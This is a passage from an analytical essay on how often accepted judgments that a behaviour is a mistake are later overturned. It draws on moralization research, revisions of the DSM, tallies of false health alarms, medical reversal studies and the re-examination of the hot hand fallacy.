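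The psychologist Paul Rozin called this kind of change *moralization*, the process by which something morally neutral takes on a moral meaning, so that a preference becomes a value. Someone who avoids meat because of cholesterol has a preference, and may eat it again if the medical advice changes. New advice about cholesterol would be irrelevant to someone whose avoidance is a value, based on the belief that killing animals is wrong. When Rozin and colleagues compared the two kinds of vegetarian in 1997, the moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting and gave more reasons for avoiding it. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, both groups liked the taste about equally. Rozin also thought that parents pass on values more effectively than preferences, and that values attract the support of governments and other institutions.

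Moralization can come after good evidence, as it did with drunk driving and, in Rozin's view, with cigarettes. Angry language about a behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of how the label began. It may help predict what would happen if the evidence changed, since people who have come to see a behaviour as wicked no longer base their judgment on data. Because a label can start out evidence-driven and become moralistic, any classification of it has to state the period it covers.

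Temperance campaigners had condemned drinking on moral grounds for more than a century before the Grand Rapids study. The measurements came before the label only if the label applies specifically to driving after drinking, rather than to drinking in general.

### A coding test that leaves out the outcome

These histories suggest four questions that a coder could answer from documents written before a chosen date:

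1. Did supporters state a mechanism by which the behaviour causes harm?
2. Did anyone compare people who behaved that way with similar people who didn't?
3. When contrary findings appeared, did supporters narrow or revise the claim?
4. Did the label fall mainly on a group that was already disliked?

A "yes" to any of the first three, or a "no" to the fourth, earns one point towards calling the label evidence-driven.

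| Question | Masturbation causes insanity (1870) | Homosexuality is a disorder (1968) | Driving after heavy drinking causes crashes (1970) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism stated? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison made? | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Claim revised? | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Disliked group? | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Points | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 |

The question about mechanism doesn't help distinguish the three labels, since all of them pass. Tissot's account of semen was as detailed as anything said about alcohol and reaction times. A clever person can supply a mechanism for almost any claim, so a coder would do better to ask whether anyone had tested it.

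Coders would disagree about whether the comparison for homosexuality counts. One would accept Bieber's comparison of 206 patients. Another would reject it because all the patients were in psychoanalysis and the analysts assessing them knew which ones were homosexual. Under a stricter rule that the comparison must have been able to go against the label, only Hooker's would count.

They would also disagree about whether doctors revised the claim about masturbation. Doctors kept making the claim despite Hunter's objection, but limited it to excess and to vulnerable people. This could be an honest refinement, or a way of making the claim impossible to refute, because any healthy masturbator could then be counted as moderate or robust. The equivalent step for drunk driving was to state the risk at measured blood alcohol levels, which anyone with a breath-testing device could check.

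The group question is hard to answer when nearly everyone engages in the behaviour. Masturbators were not a minority, though the patients who received the diagnosis were mostly young, solitary and confined. Many people who drove after drinking were ordinary citizens, but a coder who remembered the temperance campaigns might answer that drinkers were widely disliked.

If coders score masturbation generously and drunk driving strictly, both labels score 3 and the test does not separate them. Dropping the mechanism question would not help, because each label would lose a point.

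The question about revision can also let the outcome influence the coding. Supporters who respond perfectly to contrary evidence will abandon a false claim, which overturns the label. If coders count that as a revision, the labels they rate as most evidence-driven will include many that were overturned. They should count only revisions that happened before the chosen date and left the label in place.

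The three cases also can't validate the test, because its questions came from them and everyone knows how they ended. A proper trial would need coders to score obscure labels without knowing the outcomes. To find out whether labels with high scores last longer, researchers would have to follow labels forward from a fixed list. Even then, a low score would not make a label false. James I was partly right about tobacco, although his attack on it stated a mechanism and made no comparison.

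### The diagnostic manual as a register

A case history can show how a label is dropped. Psychiatrists dropped the homosexuality diagnosis through a combination of data, protest and redefinition, which a table of rates would not show. Estimating how often labels are dropped takes a complete list rather than three famous cases. The DSM is one of the few such lists, because each edition contains every category that the APA recognised, including the obscure ones.

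*The cycle of classification* (2014), a review by Roger Blashfield and colleagues, covers the manual's history from the first edition to the fifth. Their counts are:

| Edition | Year | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-I | 1952 | 128 |
| DSM-II | 1968 | 193 |
| DSM-III | 1980 | 228 |
| DSM-III-R | 1987 | 253 |
| DSM-IV | 1994 | 383 |
| DSM-5 | 2013 | 541 |

Other researchers count 106 categories in the first edition and 182 in the second, probably because they treat subtypes differently, so even the denominator depends on what counts as a category.

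Most of these categories do not label a behaviour as a mistake. A diagnosis of brain damage after an injury, for example, is not a judgment that the patient is behaving irrationally. The entries on sexual deviation and alcoholism in the manual's second edition come closer. A person with alcoholism who became intoxicated as few as four times a year was classified under "episodic excessive drinking". Someone would have to pick out the entries that condemn a behaviour before calculating anything, and there might be few of them.

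At most 128 of the 541 categories in the fifth edition can date from 1952, so at least 76% are newer and have had less time to be overturned.

Counting every name missing from a manual's next edition as an overturned label overstates how often evidence overturned one. Suppose a manual has 100 categories. In the next edition, the editors keep 60, rename 20, merge 10 into others, delete 8 that hardly anyone used, and delete 2 that research had contradicted. Matching the names would give an overturn rate of 40%, although evidence overturned only 2%.

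Real revisions contain many such changes. The second edition of the DSM dropped the word "reaction" from diagnoses such as "schizophrenic reaction", without any finding that the patients had been well. The fifth edition merged Asperger's disorder into autism spectrum disorder because clinicians could not reliably tell Asperger's from autism, which doesn't imply that people with the old diagnosis had no disorder. The 1973 change deleted the name "homosexuality" but kept the code number 302.0, so whether it is recorded as a deletion depends on whether names or codes are tracked.

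A diagnostic label can also stay in use while doctors change how they apply it. Around 1970, researchers compared hospital diagnoses in New York and London. Surís and colleagues write that London doctors would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many patients whom New York doctors called schizophrenic. "Schizophrenia" is still in the manual, so counting only the names that were dropped would miss the American diagnoses that were probably wrong.

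### Why survival in the manual is weak evidence

In *Understanding the DSM-5*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper argues that the manual's diagnostic criteria have become "locked-in", like the QWERTY keyboard. The QWERTY layout kept the keys of mechanical typewriters from jamming. Jamming is no longer a problem, but the layout remains in use because so many people have learned it. Another layout might well be faster, but switching would be too disruptive.

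American insurers usually pay for mental health care only if there is a diagnosis. The law requires them to use codes from the World Health Organization's classification, so the DSM can't differ much from it. Researchers use the DSM's criteria to choose their subjects, and schools and courts use its categories. The APA earned $5–6 million a year from sales of the fourth edition between 2005 and 2011, and has good reason to keep all these users reasonably content.

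The autism merger met resistance because many people depended on the old diagnosis. Children with an Asperger's diagnosis could be entitled to expensive one-to-one therapy, and several studies predicted that some would not meet the new criteria. Patient groups protested, and state politicians proposed laws to protect services. The APA then added a note that anyone with a well-established earlier diagnosis should receive the new one. Cooper points out that this gives the diagnosis to some people who don't meet its criteria.

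The fifth edition of the DSM reprinted the fourth edition's criteria for personality disorders, although many of the experts involved thought the criteria were wrong. Most researchers wanted to replace the categories with scales, but clinicians feared that the new system would be too hard to use. The old criteria stayed because the two sides did not reach a compromise in time.

Cooper's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)* explains that where research was thin, the committees for the third edition decided among themselves whether a diagnosis should need, say, four symptoms or five. They expected later research to correct these criteria. But insurers and researchers soon built the criteria into their work, and many proved very hard to revise.

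Lock-in can make survival much weaker evidence that a category is sound. Suppose half the categories in a manual are sound, and a sound category has a 95% chance of surviving a revision. If an unsound category has a 30% chance, 76% of the survivors will be sound. If lock-in raises that chance to 85%, only 53% will be, barely more than the 50% before the revision.

Lock-in is a matter of degree. The fifth edition, for example, made hoarding a disorder separate from obsessive-compulsive disorder, partly because the two seem to respond differently to drugs. The manual's most famous reversal came before the lock-in that Cooper describes. In 1973 the DSM was a slim book, and the APA could remove homosexuality by changing an entry on page 44 of the next printing. Revising the whole manual for the fifth edition cost about $25 million. A category as poorly supported as homosexuality might be much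 harder to remove today if insurance payments and school services were attached to it.

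## Tallies of past health warnings

Two tallies of health warnings come closer than a psychiatric manual to a record of overturned judgments. Each lists past warnings and gives a verdict on every one. In one tally 42% of the warnings were false, and in the other under 5% were. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, and neither measures how often judgments that a behaviour was a mistake were overturned.

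### Thirty-one warnings from the news

Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, took his cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 study of public alarms over technology, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book of that name. Lawless's team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology worried part of the public, and picked 45 for close study. The team meant these to be representative but followed no strict rules in choosing them, and it left out whole classes of hazard, such as mine disasters and industrial fires.

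Mazur used 31 cases from 1948 to 1971. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice from the research institute Resources for the Future for a seminar he gave there, mentions thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays, oral contraceptives and the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG).

The list's main strength is that Lawless chose his cases before anyone knew how most of them would turn out, so he couldn't favour warnings that later proved false, as Laudan did with scientific theories. Mazur then judged the cases with 30 to 50 years of hindsight, because he thought that scientists come to agree about many alleged hazards if they have enough time. Resources notes that the accepted judgments on many of the cases had changed between 1977 and the time Mazur wrote. An earlier tally might therefore have come out quite differently.

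Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) true and 13 (42%) false. If these were a random sample from a much larger set of similar warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the share of true warnings in that set would be 41% to 74%. Because that range extends below 50%, the tally doesn't establish that most such warnings were right.

That margin covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for Lawless's informal way of choosing cases or for the exclusion of warnings that never reached the news. A reviewer for *Choice*, quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book, pointed out that nobody has done a comparable study of warnings that were ignored and got little publicity but later proved true. If there were many of those, 42% is too high for warnings in general.

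### Which warnings proved true

Mazur also examined whether a newspaper reader could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the time. The best clue was the source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared on their own were also more likely to be true than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked to promote were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest, as quoted in Resources.

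The first clue, who raised the warning, could help a value learner a lot. In an invented split that fits Mazur's totals, scientists raised 16 of the 31 warnings, and 13 of those 16 were true. Officials and advocates raised the other 15, and 5 of those were true. The false share would be 19% for the scientists' warnings and 67% for the others. Someone who knew only the overall false share of 42% would trust the scientists' warnings too little and the others too much.

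But Mazur measured these traits in the same cases where he found them. According to the grant summary on Grantome, he planned to decide which warnings were valid and then search the cases for hallmarks. Such a search will often find something. In the invented split, a gap as large as the one between scientists and everyone else would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If Mazur had looked at ten unrelated traits, the chance of at least one such gap would be about 10%. The finding about sources is still plausible, because a warning from ordinary research is more likely to rest on a comparison like Doll and Hill's, but it needs to be tested on a fresh set of warnings.

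The most famous warning in the collection is Rachel Carson's attack on the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962). Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers had recently lived through a false alarm over weedkiller on cranberries and a justified one over thalidomide. Her warning looked doubtful on both clues, but Hansen and Tickner put DDT among the real risks.

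### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) started with claims that a warning had been false. It tested critics' complaint that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a suspected hazard before there is proof, leads to regulation of risks that don't exist. The European Environment Agency had already asked industry representatives for examples when it prepared a volume of case studies published in 2001, but received no suitable ones.

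The team searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books. Twenty-eight came at least partly from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), whose stated aim, in its introduction, is to separate proven risks, such as cigarettes, from unfounded scares.

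A case counted as a false alarm if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, restriction or warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner, who updated the study in 2013, took that phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it starts at 67%. If the expert bodies they consulted disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually did not count the case as a false alarm unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

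Counting the verdicts in their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

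The verdicts in the middle rows are less clear-cut than their headings suggest. Critics had argued that fear of accidents and radiation wrongly stopped the building of American nuclear plants. Hansen and Tickner rejected this partly because builders also faced high costs and the problem of radioactive waste. Waste is a hazard, but high costs have no bearing on whether the fear was justified.

The critics' case on nitrites is better. Nitrites in bacon prevent botulism, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators declined to ban them. In 1978 they instead required bacon makers to use less nitrite, along with an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of these chemicals. The critics had shown that a ban would be dangerous, but not that the worry was groundless.

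### The four accepted cases

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone in the United States. Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. By then there had been reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

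A forecast about southern corn leaf blight was also wrong. The US Department of Agriculture expected the blight to destroy much of the 1971 harvest, as it had the year before, and decided that more corn should be planted. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

The saccharin warning is closer to an ordinary judgment that a behaviour was a mistake, since it told people that something they chose to consume was bad for them. Experiments had shown that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American law required a warning on products containing it. Most scientists now think the mechanism that caused cancer in rats doesn't operate in humans, though a few disagree.

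In 1968, American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no new uses until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe at the usual doses. The US Food and Drug Administration then reviewed more than 400 animal studies and considered only five good enough to support that conclusion by themselves. Hansen and Tickner limited their verdict to the health of people who eat the food, because they could not rule out risks to workers at irradiation plants.

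None of these errors was obviously careless. Hansen and Tickner think the swine flu decision may have been reasonable even in hindsight, given how many people might have died, so it may not count as a false alarm. If officials thought there was a one in ten chance of a pandemic, a winter without one is only weak evidence that they were wrong. A British experiment provided better evidence against the alarm. Researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

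### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms but thought the team had counted many unproven risks as real. He objected, for instance, that it treated cautious upper estimates as true values, statistical associations as known causes, and an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin in the soil was dangerous. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria, which might be why the team found so few false alarms.

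The verdict on acid rain gives this some support. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A 1996 federal assessment found no known harm to most forests, but it did find damage to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Hansen and Tickner classed the risk as real because of the damage to sensitive forests. That is fair if the original warning was that acid rain harms some forests, but the evidence they cite doesn't support a warning that it was destroying forests generally.

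Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same journal issue. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner conceded that others might sort the cases somewhat differently, and that deciding whether a risk is real is partly a policy judgment. They said they had made their sorting as open as possible so that others could repeat it. With so many cases, they remained confident that genuine false alarms were few.

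The importance of Cox's objection depends on how the disputed cases should be classified. If half of the 28 cases counted as real risks were in fact unproven, moving those 14 to the undecided group would leave 4 false alarms among 31 regulated cases with a verdict, or 13%. The rate would come close to Mazur's 42% only if all 14 were false alarms, which would make 18 out of 45, or 40%. Cox showed that the criteria could hide false alarms, but he would need a case-by-case count to show that they hid that many.

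The standard for calling an alarm false was also strict. Hansen and Tickner noted that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They left the alarm over electromagnetic fields undecided, although according to the description of Mazur's book, research does not support the claim that fields from power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. Both this strict standard and the lenient one for calling an alarm real lower the measured rate of false alarms.

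### Why 42% and 4.5% measure different things

Mazur's figure is the share of publicised warnings that proved false, while the 4.5% is the share of critics' accusations of overreaction that proved correct. If the critics had some skill at spotting false alarms, their list should contain a higher proportion of them than a neutral list would, and the rate among all regulated hazards, judged by the same criteria, should be even lower than 4.5%. But Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies call any inconvenient warning a scare, whatever the evidence. To the extent that this is true, the critics' list is weak evidence about regulation in general.

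Hansen and Tickner's requirement that regulators acted makes sense for a study of regulation, but a tally of mistake labels doesn't need it. Many people wrongly believed that giving children the MMR vaccine was a mistake. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out of their false alarms because no government stopped parents from vaccinating, but a tally of mistake labels should count it as overturned if the belief was widely enough shared.

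The 32 undecided cases also stay in the denominator of the 4.5%. Mazur gave every warning one verdict or the other and had no undecided group. The same 88 cases yield very different rates depending on how one treats the groups:

| Way of counting | False alarms | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Leave out undecided cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Leave out undecided and unregulated cases | 4 | 45 | 9% |
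| Keep only cases judged real or false | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| Leave out undecided cases and count all unregulated ones as false | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| The same, and count all "too narrow" cases as false | 22 | 56 | 39% |

The last two rows are upper limits, because some of the unregulated and "too narrow" alarms were probably justified. The table includes the "too narrow" group because a tally is fairest when it counts each claim separately. If second-hand smoke causes lung cancer but not breast cancer, the claim about breast cancer is false, even though avoiding the smoke is still sensible. The count of 39% is nearly as high as Mazur's and leaves Hansen and Tickner's verdicts unchanged.

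The two tallies also share some cases. Hansen and Tickner's list cites Mazur for seven alleged false alarms, none of which they accepted as false. They classed mercury in fish and MSG as real risks and left the cranberry scare undecided. They put the other four, which include the chemical spray Mace and laundry detergents, in their remaining groups. If Mazur had judged both mercury in fish and MSG false, and Hansen and Tickner were right about them, his corrected count would be 20 true and 11 false, lowering the false share from 42% to 35%. Disagreement over those two cases therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

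The four accepted false alarms were the same in 2013 as in 2007. Six years is a short time, though, and the 32 undecided cases are the most likely to change. Some were very new when the team judged them. Six of the 88 cases came from a list of the unfounded scares of 2004, and five of those ended up undecided. If a quarter of the undecided cases prove false and the rest prove real, 12 of the 77 regulated cases with a verdict will be false alarms, or about 16%.

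### From a warning to a shared judgment

A warning becomes a mistake label only if most people come to believe it, and many of Mazur's 31 warnings may never have been widely believed. If people accept true warnings more often than false ones, labels will be more reliable than warnings. Suppose that 42 of 100 warnings are false, and that people come to accept 80% of the true warnings and 20% of the false ones. About 46 true warnings and 8 false ones would become labels, so only 15% of the labels would be wrong. If people accepted both kinds equally often, 42% of the labels would be wrong.

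Mazur found that the warnings people heard most about were no more likely to be true than the others. If people believed whatever they heard most often, false warnings would have led them to judge a behaviour a mistake as easily as true ones, which is a reason not to assume that many false warnings were filtered out. Regulation may be a better filter, since officials usually have to defend a rule in public and sometimes in court. Hansen and Tickner's low rate of false alarms is consistent with this, but it could also be a result of their criteria, if Cox is right about them.

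Many cases in the two tallies, such as the ozone layer and the storage of radioactive waste, aren't about personal conduct. Of the four accepted false alarms, only saccharin and irradiated food involve a personal choice, and in both cases the evidence of harm came from animals. Researchers could look for tumours in rats and later check whether people developed them too. Claims that a habit weakens the character or ruins a marriage are much harder to check, so a rate based on health warnings is probably least informative about judgments that rest on disapproval.

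## Labels put to a new experiment

The tallies of health warnings were based on whatever evidence had appeared since the original claims. Researchers sometimes design an experiment to test an accepted judgment instead. Doctors and psychologists have done this often enough for others to count the results.

### Established treatments in new trials

A *medical reversal* happens when a randomized trial shows that a treatment already in use is no better than doing less or than what doctors did before. Chance decides who gets the treatment in such a trial, so the groups should otherwise be alike. For *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched two leading journals from 2003 to 2017 and a third from 2011 to 2017. In one trial they found, people on a weight-loss programme who wore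 a fitness tracker lost 3.5 kg in two years, while those who instead used a self-monitoring website lost 5.9 kg. In another, thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke, made almost no difference to how many patients developed blood clots.

A reversal overturns advice to do something, but it can also overturn a judgment that a behaviour was a mistake, because a doctor who calls a treatment standard implies that a patient who refuses it is making a mistake. For example, American and British obstetricians' colleges supported immediate delivery for women whose waters broke after 34 weeks of pregnancy but before full term, because the baby might catch an infection. In a trial of about 1,800 women, 2% of the babies delivered at once had a serious infection, compared with 3% of those whose mothers waited, a difference that could easily be chance. The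 babies whose mothers waited had less trouble breathing. On this evidence, a woman who preferred to wait was not making a mistake.

Reversal rates are less useful for judging whether a habit was rightly called a mistake. Researchers can't randomly assign people to smoke or gamble for twenty years, so the trials mostly test things that doctors prescribe or recommend.

### How the denominator sets the rate

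Two similar studies came out before and after this one. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, covered one leading journal from 2001 to 2010. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, covered three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. The shares in the last three rows follow from their counts:

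| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Haslam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,044 | 7,036 | 5,592 |
| Tests of any medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 | 1,542 |
| Tests of an established practice | 363 | 1,644 | 495 |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of all articles | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| Share of all tests | 11% | 13% | 4% |
| Share of tests of an established practice | 40% | 24% | 13% |

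The share in the bottom row is the closest to an overturn rate, because a trial of a new treatment can't reverse an established one. Haslam and colleagues took their 4% as a sign that most cancer treatments in use have good evidence behind them. But two thirds of the trials they counted tested new treatments, and among the trials that could have produced a reversal, the rate was three times as high.

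The gap between 40% and 24% seems to come largely from how the two teams applied the word "established". Prasad and colleagues classed 27% of their tests as tests of an established practice, while Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed 54% that way. The later team counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show that anyone used it outside a trial, and they acknowledged that this definition may be broad. As a share of all tests, reversals were similar in the two studies, at 11% and 13%. If the later team had classed only 27% of its trials as tests of established practice and still found all 396 reversals, its rate would have been about 49%.

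The share of reversals also differed by journal. In the later study, it was 9% of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the journal Prasad and colleagues used, compared with 5% in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and 4% in the *Lancet*.

The low rate for cancer is harder to explain. In the cancer journals, new treatments failed in 46% of their trials and established ones in 14%. The earlier study found the reverse, with new practices failing in 17% of trials and established ones in 40%. Cancer doctors may have chosen their standard treatments better, but editors' choices about which trials to publish may also explain some of the difference between 40% and 13%. Editors of a general journal might publish a trial of a new drug mainly when the drug works, and a trial of an old one mainly when the result is a surprise, while readers of a specialist journal also want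 to know when new drugs fail.

Leaving out inconclusive trials also changes the rate. Of the 363 tests of established practice in the 2013 study, 138 reaffirmed the practice and 79 were inconclusive. Without those 79, the reversal rate rises from 40% to 51%.

### What counts as failing a trial

All three teams based their verdicts mostly on whether a trial reached its main goal, which usually means a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *how to think about medical reversals* (2019), is sympathetic to the 2019 study but objects to using significance as the deciding test, because a treatment that probably helps a little will often miss the threshold.

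Two of the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted come from trials that failed to show a practice worked but didn't show it was useless. In one, researchers offered some women yearly mammograms from about age 40 and left others to their usual care. After nearly 11 years, the women offered mammograms had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the margin of error ran from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted this as a reversal of the advice to screen women in their forties. In the other trial, 9.4% of pregnant smokers quit with nicotine patches and 7.6% with a placebo.

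Trials that missed a real benefit could account for many of the apparent reversals. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for. If 100 established treatments all had exactly that benefit, about 20 would still fail their trials, which is not far from the 24% in the table. Missed benefits can't explain every reversal, because some treatments did worse than the alternative, as the fitness trackers did. The team also looked for systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials. Reviews contradicted 19 of the initial 415 apparent reversals, so the team dropped those 19. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209, were inconclusive on 109 and did not exist for 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals gives 209 out of 1,644, or about 13%.

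It is also unclear what counts as one reversal. Two of the 20 that the team describes in detail come from trials of the same operation, heart bypass surgery on a beating heart, so at least one practice appears twice.

### Which practices get tested

A trial of an established treatment takes years and a lot of money, and doctors hesitate to withhold a treatment they are sure of, so researchers usually test a practice only after somebody doubts it. The neurologist Steven Novella made this point about the 40% figure on the website Science-Based Medicine, and warned against reading it as the share of all medical practice that doesn't work.

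Researchers are more likely to test treatments they doubt, which distorts this rate just as memory distorts a list of famous mistakes. If 10% of established treatments are useless, and researchers are six times as likely to test a useless one as a good one, 40% of the tested treatments will fail even if every trial gives the right answer.

There is much scope for such selection because most practices have never been rigorously tested. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of the recommendations in the main American heart guidelines rest on the best grade of evidence. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research, told Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors had long ago adopted many of the practices that later failed, with little or no evidence. If the untested practices began in the same way, their failure rate could be high too.

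Other selection effects lower the rate. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial that could end the sales of a successful product. Haslam and colleagues found that industry helped to fund 41% of the cancer reversals, compared with 78% of cancer trials overall. They also cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials go unreported. A useless treatment that everyone trusts may never be tested. The cancer treatments in their list had been in use for a median of 9 years before the trial that reversed them, and one for 50 years. Even so, the published rates are probably too high for established practice as a whole, because most of these trials were started by people who doubted the treatment. Nobody has measured how much too high the rates are.

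The rates are easier to defend if they are applied only to accepted medical judgments that researchers doubted enough to test, with results published in a leading journal. Somewhere between an eighth and two fifths of those judgments fail.

### The hot hand

Psychologists have called many ordinary ways of thinking irrational, and re-examination has overturned one of their best-known judgments. Basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the *hot hand*, the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded that this belief was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Economists and psychologists accepted the conclusion for about thirty years, and it appeared in bestselling books on human error. Professional players and coaches consistently rejected it.

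The main test used 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Each took about 100 shots from a distance where they could expect to make half. On average the players made 49% of their shots after at least three hits in a row and 45% after at least three misses. For the 25 players who had both kinds of streak, the average difference was 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers inferred that hits and misses came in random order, like coin tosses, and that people were seeing patterns in noise.

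Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, found an error in the method that hundreds of readers had missed. It shows up even when someone flips a fair coin three times, writes down every flip that comes straight after a head, and works out what share of those flips were heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips that come after a head | Share that are heads |
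|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | ½ |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two sequences have no share to record. The average share over the other six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + ½ + 1) ÷ 6, which is 5/12, or about 42%, although nearly everyone expects ½.

The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The average falls below a half because each sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts the same as HTT, which contributes one tail.

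The proof for longer sequences uses the same idea. Suppose we pick one of the written-down flips at random. If a given flip was a head, the flip after it goes on the list too, so the given flip has more competition and less chance of being picked. If it was a tail, the next flip stays off the list. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the picked flip is a head = [*P*(picked | head) ÷ *P*(picked | tail)] × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*),

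where *p* is the coin's chance of heads. The ratio in square brackets is below 1 for every flip except the last in the sequence, where it equals 1 because no flip follows. The expected share of heads is therefore below *p*.

The bias shrinks as the sequence gets longer but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 35%. The Cornell test compared the hit rate after hits with the hit rate after misses, and the bias lowers the first and raises the second. A player who made half of 100 shots in random order would be expected to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses, so a small positive difference was a sign of streaks.

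When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's own shooting percentage, the average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, about the gap between a middling three-point shooter and the best one in the NBA. Of the 25 players, 19 shot better after hits. They got similar results when they shuffled each player's hits and misses many times and compared the real order with the shuffled ones, which have the same bias.

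Other researchers had replicated the 1985 study's result, but they had used the same faulty method. In a replication with Olympic players, shooters did 2 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Each had taken only 40 shots, so random shooting would be expected to look 20 points worse, and the corrected figure is about 18 points better. Earlier researchers had also read data from the league's annual three-point contest as evidence against the hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo extended those data to 28 years and found that, after correction, shooters did 8 points better following three hits.

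### How much of the label survives

Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accepted that the old method was biased but thought the new conclusion was too strong. They looked for individual players whose shots were clearly not random, using a test strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm among the 26 players low. The test identified only one player, who had missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. Without him, they found little evidence of streaks in the Cornell data. They also calculated that the Cornell experiment and three other shooting experiments were too small to detect hot hands of a realistic size.

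Miller and Sanjurjo had found five players with significant streaks, where chance would produce one or two. The two results are compatible, because a test designed to avoid any false alarm will miss many real effects. *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2024) has since reported strong evidence of the hot hand across four controlled experiments, and in the same individuals over six months. Expert observers could also predict which shooters would get hottest.

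Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, defended part of the original label. He distinguished the claim that there is no hot hand, which he thought had been refuted, from the claim that people expect a stronger one than there is. For example, a player might make 45% of shots overall and 50% after two hits, while the crowd expects 60%.

Simonsohn's best evidence comes from bets that the Cornell players placed on their own next shots. Hitting the previous shot correlated 0.40 with betting on a hit, but only 0.05 with making the next shot. The faulty method can't explain this gap, because it would affect both figures equally. To show how extreme 0.40 is, he simulated a player who shoots like one of the league's worst after a miss and like its best after three hits. Even that player's shots had a correlation of only 0.17.

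The replication with Olympic players found almost the same correlations as the original, 0.45 for bets and 0.06 for shots. The correlations for recreational players' bets were weaker, between 0.25 and 0.29, but still far above those for their shots. So people's tendency to bet on streaks has replicated well.

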